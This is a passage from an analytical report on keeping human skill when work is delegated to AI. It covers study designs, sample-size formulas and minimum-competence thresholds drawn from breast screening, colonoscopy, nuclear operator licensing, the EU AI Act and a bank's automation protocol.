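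A lower minimum may do little harm. If the English link between volume and recalls is entirely due to practice, a drop from 5,000 to 2,800 readings would raise the recall rate from 5.3% to about 5.7%, or four more women in every 1,000, with no change in detection. But that estimate comes from readers who worked without AI and saw the usual mix of images. A minimum also ensures enough data to judge each reader. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that it takes 2,770 screening mammograms a year to be 95% confident that a doctor performs adequately, a number that a reader at 2,800 would barely reach.

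Counting AI-assisted readings does not make up the shortfall, because the 2,800 already includes them. If a regulator excluded them, a reader who always worked with AI would have no qualifying readings. Giving more weight to hard images could bring the nominal total back to 5,000. About 360 of the original 5,000 readings would be of high-scoring images, and roughly the same number would remain among the 2,800. Each would have to count as seven ordinary readings, and there is no evidence for that or any other weight.

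Test sets measure skill directly and can include far more cancers than ordinary work does. At the rate in MASAI's standard group, 5,000 readings contain about 34 cancers, including those diagnosed later. A test set with 60 cancers would measure a detection rate of 80% with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. However, people may behave differently when their answers affect no patient. A set full of cancers is also poor practice for screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. In one US test set, 43% of the images showed cancer. A set used to check whether people keep their skills would also need many normal images, since a loss of skill may first appear as false alarms.

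For a programme that adopts AI now, a minimum caseload of about 2,800 combined with regular tests without AI seems the most defensible choice. It does not rely on the old minimum, which never had much evidence behind it, and the tests would reveal a decline in readers' skill that might not show in the programme's overall results. The tests should also include some images with wrong AI scores, because a reader who does well alone may still follow the AI when it is wrong.

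## Designing a study and deriving a threshold from it

Unlike the regulators who set minimum caseloads in breast screening, a sector about to adopt AI can still measure how accuracy falls as practice declines, if it plans the study before the first site starts using AI. The example below is colonoscopy, because clinics already record the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and large studies have compared it with later cancers. The clinics and results in the example are invented.

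### A five-year schedule

Suppose twelve clinics plan to introduce the same AI. They draw lots to form three groups of four, which start a year apart.

| Year | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| 2 | AI | No AI | No AI |
| 3 | AI, then three months without it | AI | No AI |
| 4 | AI | AI, then three months without it | AI |
| 5 | AI | AI | AI, then three months without it |

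The first year provides a baseline, which has to be long enough to reveal a trend. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a scalable training program on the quality of colonoscopy performance*, followed 86 US doctors for three years before and after a 30-minute online course. Before the course, ADR was rising by 0.58 percentage points a quarter, or about 2.3 points a year. With that trend, a three-point loss caused by AI over a year would have appeared as a fall of only 0.7 points in a simple before-and-after comparison. The doctors' ADR also rose by about 3 points immediately after the course. Clinics in the study should therefore record every course and every change of equipment, since either could hide a loss of skill.

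The staggered start helps separate the effect of AI from changes that affect every clinic, such as the suspension of Poland's screening programme partway through the study there. If ADR without AI falls by five points in the first group and by two points in the clinics still waiting, the AI probably accounts for about three points of the first group's fall. Drawing lots matters because the keenest clinics would otherwise go first.

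Once a clinic has the AI, a computer switches it off on randomly chosen days, at short notice so that nobody can move difficult patients to another day. Researchers can use these days to measure how well doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. The days also give doctors practice, so the study should test the effect of having more or fewer of them. In each group, two randomly chosen clinics could work without AI on 10% of days and the other two on 30%. If every clinic had the same percentage, the study could show that skill fell but not how much practice would have prevented it.

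### Three months without AI

The withdrawal period lets researchers distinguish disengagement from deskilling, because attention should recover sooner than lost skill. Margondai and colleagues expect attention to return within a session and competence to return only with sustained practice, but their account is theoretical and includes no measurements. Three months allows time for either recovery to be slower than expected, if the researchers report results for each week instead of averaging them.

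The first two weeks matter most for emergencies and are the hardest to measure. If 100 doctors each do 20 examinations in that time, the study can reliably detect only a fall of about three points or more. A test on the first day would help, in which each doctor could watch the same recorded examinations, without AI, and mark every polyp.

Seeded errors are also safest in recordings, because no patient depends on the answer. In some recordings, the AI would miss a polyp or mark normal tissue. Doctors would take this test soon after learning to use the AI and again every year, with new recordings of similar difficulty. The score should be kept separate from the unaided score.

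### Beginners and decision-makers

Trainees need a separate analysis that compares them after the same number of examinations rather than on the same date. The comparison group is the trainees who start at clinics that don't have the AI yet, and there will be few of them. If trainees' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, comparing eight who learned with AI to eight who learned without it could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more. To detect a much smaller difference, several countries would have to pool their trainees.

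To track who really decides, the researchers could examine a random sample of 100 decisions each year and record who proposed each one, what the signer had seen, and whether the signer changed anything. They could also use the measures of deference described for police and child-welfare screeners. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) suggests that important doubts can disappear along the way even when the analyst, the AI that summarises the analysis and the manager who writes the briefing all do their jobs well. Researchers could list the caveats in the original analysis and count how many reached the signer. If that share fell from eight in ten to three in ten over five years, the signer would be losing real authority even if the override rate stayed the same. Hill's theory still needs testing, but the loss of caveats is easy to measure.

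In a clinic, the yearly record should also cover who sets the AI's sensitivity and who is allowed to switch it off. A supplier that changes a setting at every site can affect more decisions than any one doctor.

### Ethics, cost and dropout

Days without AI may harm patients. In the studies described earlier, AI raised ADR by about 2 percentage points in everyday practice and 8 in randomised trials. At those rates, 1,000 examinations without AI would leave 20 to 80 more people with an undetected adenoma. Most adenomas never become cancer, and examination without AI was the standard of care until recently, so a trial is defensible if patients know about it and can refuse.

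That defence will weaken if AI turns out to prevent cancers. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an analysis of more than 3 million colonoscopies, presented in 2026, in which fewer patients developed cancer between examinations after AI was introduced. But the analysis compared 2015–2019 with 2022–2025, and doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons, as Corley's doctors did before their course.

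Clinics could reduce the risk by delaying the AI's help instead of withholding it. The doctor would inspect one stretch of bowel unaided, then see what the software had marked before moving on. Patients would lose little, although doctors who know that help is coming may look less carefully.

The doctors also need protection. If they could lose their jobs over a poor score, many would refuse to take part or would prepare for the tests. The clinics should agree in advance that employers will see only group results, except when a doctor scores low enough to endanger patients.

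The extra work a study requires depends on how much work the AI saves. In breast screening, the Swedish procedure would cut 200,000 readings a year to about 112,000. Returning to two unaided readers for a randomly chosen tenth of the women would add back about 8,800 readings, less than twice the minimum annual caseload for one reader in England. That seems a modest amount of work to find out whether 40 readers are keeping their skills. The withdrawal period requires more, because the programme needs its old staffing for three months.

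Dropout can hide a loss of skill. Suppose 80 of 100 doctors lose one point of ADR and 20 lose eleven, an average loss of three. If those 20 leave before the withdrawal period because they dislike working without AI, the measured loss is one point. METR's developers similarly avoided doing tasks without AI. Assigning whole clinics makes refusal harder than asking individuals to volunteer, and a short test for everyone who leaves would show whether they differ from those who stay. Researchers should also count people in the group they were assigned to, even if they later use AI when they shouldn't.

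### How many cases and how many doctors

The number of cases depends mostly on the smallest fall that the study must be able to detect. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ before and p₂ after, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of cases in each period. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 28% to 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.389 / 0.0009, or about 3,400.

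| Fall in unaided ADR | Unaided cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 28% to 22% | 810 |
| 28% to 25% | 3,400 |
| 28% to 26% | 7,700 |
| 28% to 27% | 31,300 |

The Polish study, with 795 unaided examinations in one group and 648 in the other, was about the right size to detect a fall of six percentage points but far too small to detect a fall of three.

These figures treat every examination as independent, which would be reasonable only if all doctors changed by the same amount. In reality, some may lose ten points and others none, and a study with few doctors may happen to include the wrong ones. If τ is the standard deviation of the true changes between doctors and m the number of cases per doctor in each period, the number of doctors needed to detect a three-point fall is roughly

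J = 7.84 × (0.389/m + τ²) / 0.0009

With τ at 5 points (0.05), an invented but plausible figure, the formula gives these results.

| Unaided cases per doctor in each period | Doctors needed | Total cases in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 158 | 3,950 |
| 100 | 56 | 5,600 |
| 400 | 31 | 12,400 |

Adding doctors therefore helps more than adding cases per doctor. With fewer than 22 doctors, no number of cases would be enough, and the Polish and Norwegian studies both had fewer than 22.

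A realistic study has to be larger still. If a fifth of the doctors leave, it has to start with 70 to finish with 56. Subtracting the change at clinics that are still waiting adds their chance variation to the result, so two groups of equal size would each need about twice as many doctors. A staggered design offsets part of that increase because most clinics serve first as the comparison and later as users. Clinics may also differ in how they change, and twelve clinics are too few to average out those differences very well. A statistician should simulate the exact schedule before anyone settles the sample size.

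### What it takes to claim that skill was kept

A very small study will rarely find a significant fall in skill even if there is one, so finding none does not show that skill stayed the same. To support the claim that skill stayed about the same, researchers use an equivalence test. Before the study starts, they choose a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. Afterwards, they check whether the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. If only a loss would be a problem, they can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower end of the interval.

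With a margin of three points, invented results would lead to these conclusions.

| Estimated change in ADR | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.5 to +0.5 | Doctors kept their skill, within the margin |
| −1 | −5 to +3 | The study cannot tell |
| −2 | −2.8 to −1.2 | Doctors lost some skill, but less than the margin |
| −5 | −6.5 to −3.5 | Doctors lost more than the margin |

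The result for Norway's experienced doctors resembles the second row, since it was compatible with a fall of about five points. If skill has not changed, a study needs about 3,500 cases in each period for an 80% chance of showing that any loss is smaller than three points, again before allowing for differences between doctors. Showing that any loss is smaller than one point would require about 32,000 cases in each period.

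Careless work is more dangerous in an equivalence test than in an ordinary study. If doctors secretly leave the AI on during the randomly chosen days without it, their unaided scores will look better than they are. This makes a real loss harder to find in an ordinary study, but in an equivalence test it can lead researchers to conclude that there was no loss. The software should therefore log when it was running, so that the study doesn't rely on doctors to report it.

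The margin should be based on the harm that a loss of skill would cause. Setting a threshold for a sector also requires knowing that harm.

### From lower detection to more cancers

Setting a threshold requires knowing how practice affects skill, how skill affects harm, and how much harm a sector is willing to tolerate. The random days in the study show how practice affects skill. Nobody has measured how skill affects harm in most professions, but there is a good deal of evidence for colonoscopy.

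*Adenoma detection rate and risk of colorectal cancer and death* (2014) covered 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 US specialists and found 712 cancers that appeared between six months and ten years afterwards. Patients whose doctors were in the lowest fifth by adenoma detection rate (ADR) developed 9.8 cancers per 10,000 person-years (one person followed for one year is a person-year). The rates for the next four fifths were 8.6, 8.0, 7.0 and 4.8. Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer, a figure that many later papers repeat. Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer*, found the same 3% among 735,396 patients whose colonoscopy had not found cancer.

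If the relation is causal and works in both directions, a doctor who loses six points of ADR multiplies the risk of cancer by 1/0.97⁶, or 1.20. Schottinger's patients developed 619 cancers in about 2.4 million person-years, or 26 for every 10,000 people followed for ten years, so a 20% increase would be small in absolute terms, about five additional cancers.

The low cancer rate is also the reason to measure ADR instead of waiting for cancers. To detect a 20% increase in cancers with 80% power, a study would need about 940 cases, which at this rate would require about 3.7 million patient-years of follow-up.

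Doctors with a high ADR may differ from their colleagues in other ways, for example by removing polyps more completely. Evidence on doctors whose rate changed is therefore more useful than comparisons between doctors. Corley and colleagues reported that, after the online course, each point a doctor gained in ADR was associated with a 4% lower risk among that doctor's patients. This makes a causal link more likely, although the doctors who improved most may also have become more careful in general.

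Even if the link is causal, it might not hold when AI causes the loss of skill. If that loss mainly makes doctors miss very small adenomas, each lost point would lead to fewer extra cancers than the US figures imply.

### Does every point matter?

Pilonis and colleagues, in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 patients of 789 screening doctors in Poland for a median of ten years. Their results suggest that raising a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) stops reducing patients' colorectal cancer risk once the ADR reaches 26%.

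| Doctor's ADR at the start | Cancers per 100,000 person-years if the doctor improved | If the doctor did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 26% | 31.8 | 40.7 |
| Above 26% | 23.4 | 22.5 |

*Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer*, an earlier study of the Polish programme, fits the first row. It compared patients of doctors whose ADR rose into the top fifth, which began at only about 25%, with patients of doctors whose ADR did not improve. The first group had roughly a quarter of the second group's risk of cancer between examinations.

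The second row is much weaker evidence. The difference of 0.9 has a confidence interval from 6.5 fewer cancers to 8.3 more. At 3% per point, an improvement of six points would prevent about 3.8 of the 22.5 cancers, which is well inside that interval. The Polish data are therefore compatible with a continued benefit above 26%, and showing that there is none would require an equivalence test. Fewer doctors could be studied at that level, since 73% had started below 26%, as Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26% linked to* (2025) reported. The researchers also counted doctors who stayed in the highest of six groups as improved even if their rate had not risen, so the improved group above 26% may include doctors who did not improve.

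Other studies found a benefit at higher rates. In Schottinger's data, the risk kept falling across a broad range of ADR, and Lee, a co-author, used these results to argue for higher minimums in *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies*. ACP Gastroenterology (2022) reported a Dutch study in which each additional point of ADR was associated with a 5% lower risk, even though the median ADR was 67%. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* found that hospitals in Taiwan with a high ADR examined 29% of patients but accounted for only 12% of later cancers. But the Dutch and Taiwanese patients had already had a positive stool test, so many more of them had adenomas to find. A rate of 67% among them may reflect no more skill than a much lower rate in ordinary screening, and neither study can show what limit elsewhere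 would be equivalent to 26% in Poland.

The evidence suggests that the benefit continues above 26%, though it may be smaller there. Because this evidence is not conclusive, a regulator should calculate the threshold twice, once assuming the benefit continues above 26% and once assuming it stops there.

### A minimum rate and a limit on delegation

The third link is a value judgment and can't be derived from data. Suppose a sector decides that patients examined without AI may face at most 10% more cancers than before AI was in use. At 3% per point, that allows a loss of ln(1.10)/−ln(0.97), or 3.1 points. The next table compares the US relation, in which every point matters, with a version of the Polish relation in which only points below 26% matter, also at 3% each.

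| | Every point matters | Only points below 26% matter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers if ADR falls from 28% to 22% | 20% | 13% |
| Extra cancers if ADR falls from 40% to 34% | 20% | None |
| Lowest acceptable ADR for a doctor who started at 28% | 24.9% | 22.9% |
| Lowest acceptable ADR for a doctor who started at 40% | 36.9% | 22.9% |

The two views lead to similar minimums for a doctor who starts near 28%, but the minimums differ by 14 points for a very good doctor. The minimums in the first column also have the awkward result that a doctor at 36% would fail while a colleague at 25% passed. A sector could avoid this by limiting the number of cancers per 10,000 patients instead of the increase, so that everyone who sees similar patients has the same minimum.

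The study then converts the minimum into an amount of practice. Suppose doctors start with an unaided ADR of 28%, and after two years it is 22% among those who did 10% of their examinations without AI and 25% among those who did 30%. If the relationship between these points is a straight line, a minimum of 24.9% requires about 29% of examinations without AI, which limits delegation to 71%, and a minimum of 22.9% requires 16%, which limits it to 84%. A third group of clinics, where doctors do 20% of examinations without AI, would show whether the line is straight. Because the estimates are uncertain, a cautious regulator would require enough practice to keep the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the average, above the minimum.

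*Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a 2026 review, traces the existing minimum rates in colonoscopy partly to the 2014 US study and to another in which patients of doctors with an ADR under 20% had at least ten times the risk of cancer between examinations. But those minimums apply to a doctor's ordinary work. When a clinic nearly always uses AI, the unaided skill its doctors need also depends on how often they work without it. If 1% of a million patients are examined without AI, a six-point drop in ADR would cause about five additional cancers in ten years among the whole million.

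### How often to refresh a skill

Where operators hardly ever do the task by hand, a sector may prefer to set an interval between refresher courses. With the decay curve used earlier, skill falls from its starting level S₀ to a floor F after

t = ln(S₀/F) / k

where k is the rate of forgetting. Let skill be the chance that an operator handles a takeover correctly. If it is 0.95 after training, the floor is 0.80 and k is 2% a month, then t = ln(0.95/0.80)/0.02 = 8.6 months. All three values are invented.

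The floor itself should depend on how often operators have to take over. If that happens q times a year for each operator, and the sector tolerates r failed takeovers per operator a year, then q(1 − F) may not exceed r, so

F = 1 − r/q

Suppose the sector tolerates one failure in 50 years of an operator's work, so r is 0.02. The table gives the longest interval, in months, between courses.

| How often an operator must take over | Skill floor | Decay of 1% a month | 2% a month | 4% a month |
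|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 0.60 | 46 | 23 | 11.5 |
| Once in 10 years | 0.80 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Once in 5 years | 0.90 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Doubling the rate of forgetting halves the interval, but doubling the frequency of takeovers can shorten it by more than two-thirds. A sector therefore needs good records of how often its AI fails, as well as tests of its staff.

An interval set for the average operator will be too long for those who forget faster. If k averages 2% but is 4% for one person, that person's skill will be about 0.67 after 8.6 months, below the floor of 0.80. Testing people at the start of each course, before they practise, would identify the faster forgetters and show whether the assumed rate of forgetting was right.

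Where failures do great harm, refresher courses may not be enough. If the sector tolerates only one failed takeover in 500 years of work and takeovers happen once in ten years, the floor is 0.98, above the 0.95 operators have on the day they finish training. The sector would need better training, a second person, or another system to take over in the operator's place.

### When a second system can take over

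The same formula supports the view that human skill sometimes needs no floor. F falls to zero if takeovers are so rare that r is at least as large as q. A backup system can make them that rare. Suppose the AI fails once in five years and a backup handles 95% of those failures. The operator then has to step in only once in 100 years. Since one failure in 50 years is tolerated, even an operator who always failed would be acceptable.

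This argument depends on how the backup performs when the first system has failed, which may be very different from how it performs on an average day. If both systems were trained on the same data, they may well fail on the same cases. If the backup handled only half of the failures, the operator would have to step in once in ten years, and the floor would return to 0.80. A backup also leaves supervisory skill untested. Someone may still have to notice that the first system is wrong, unless the backup detects this.

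US nuclear law now applies a version of this argument to reactors. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets criteria for plants that stay safe without human action. The owner must show that safety does not depend on anything operators do, and that no credible human error can disable the safety features. Plants can meet the second condition through physical characteristics, which makes the backup far more independent than a second AI would be. The rule is part of a new framework, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026).

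Operators of such plants work under a general licence, set out in eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*. Even with strong evidence that a human takeover is unnecessary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose lighter rules for these operators but kept a minimum standard. Under eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, they must still pass examinations and stop working if they fail, although the plant may propose how often to hold the examinations.

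### Nuclear operators' licences

The rules for existing US reactors, in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, are among the most complete examples of a threshold for human skill. They combine a minimum amount of practice, a test and a way for people who fall short to requalify.

| Requirement | Rule for power reactors |
|---|---|
| Practice | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
| Return after too little practice | 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a tour of the plant and shift handovers |
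| Test of skill | An operating test every year, plus a written examination |
| Rare events | Emergencies such as a loss of coolant every year, and others, such as a faulty automatic control system, every two years |

Seven quiet shifts would teach operators little about an emergency, but they may practise rare events on a simulator. This removes a weakness of the pilots' recency rule. NRC inspection guidance confirms that the written examination takes place every two years.

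The regulation does not derive the seven shifts or the 40 hours from data on forgetting, and in Part 53 the NRC has moved away from a fixed number. For new plants that rely on human action, eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires a full examination at least every 24 months and bars anyone who fails from duty until they retrain and pass. Instead of setting a number of shifts, it requires each plant to propose a programme that keeps its operators proficient and to get the NRC's approval. That would suit a threshold derived from a plant's own data, but it could also let an owner argue for very little practice if the NRC doesn't ask for evidence.

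The older rules may also change. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists them among the regulations under revision. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regs Get a Speedy Green Light for Reactor Reviews* gives 9 November 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the proposal.

### The EU AI Act and a protocol from a bank

The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be competent, but it does not quantify competence. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under the 2024 text, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing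 them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should therefore check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

A clinic could not tell from these articles whether a doctor with an unaided ADR of 23% is competent, or how a court would decide the question. A law that covers recruitment, policing and medical devices can hardly set one threshold for all of them. Each sector could set its own, using the kind of evidence described above, which would give the law's general wording a definite meaning in that sector.

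By contrast, *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) sets a numerical threshold for each criterion. It presents a protocol from an AI laboratory at the bank Santander for deciding whether to automate a role. Automating the role must first have an expected net benefit of at least 15%. The role is then scored from 0 to 1 on four risks: loss of tacit knowledge, reduced resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust and morale. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them, or a weighted average of 0.60 or more, rules out full automation.

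The score for tacit knowledge, for example, is

0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is the share of the role's judgement that someone could write down as rules. In the paper's examples, software architecture review scores 0.80 and stays with people, while invoice entry scores 0 and goes to the AI.

The laboratory's staff chose the weights and cut-offs by consensus in early 2026. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say so and list what is missing, including results from past decisions and a test of whether two analysts would score a role alike. They report that three of their four examples would keep the same outcome if the cut-offs rose by 14%. But those three score 0.80 to 0.83, well above the 0.70 cut-off, so the result shows only that they are not borderline and provides no evidence that harm begins at 0.70. The cut-off for the average has even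 less support, because only one of the four roles reaches that check, with a score of 0.10.

The protocol also warns when AI handles 80% or more of the working time in a process, which amounts to a limit on delegation. The warning is dropped if regulation requires a person to stay involved in one of the steps. This exception rests on the assumption that a person with formal authority can take over if the AI fails, but that person may have neither the skill nor the time to do more than sign off.

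A cut-off chosen by judgement can still be a reasonable start, because a sector needs one before a five-year study ends. The sector should record the number as provisional and state which measurement would change it. The protocol assumes that its tacit-knowledge score rises by 0.03 a year as the AI takes over routine cases. Yearly unaided tests could show whether people in automated roles lose skill at a steady rate, and the bank could then replace the assumed figure with a measured one.
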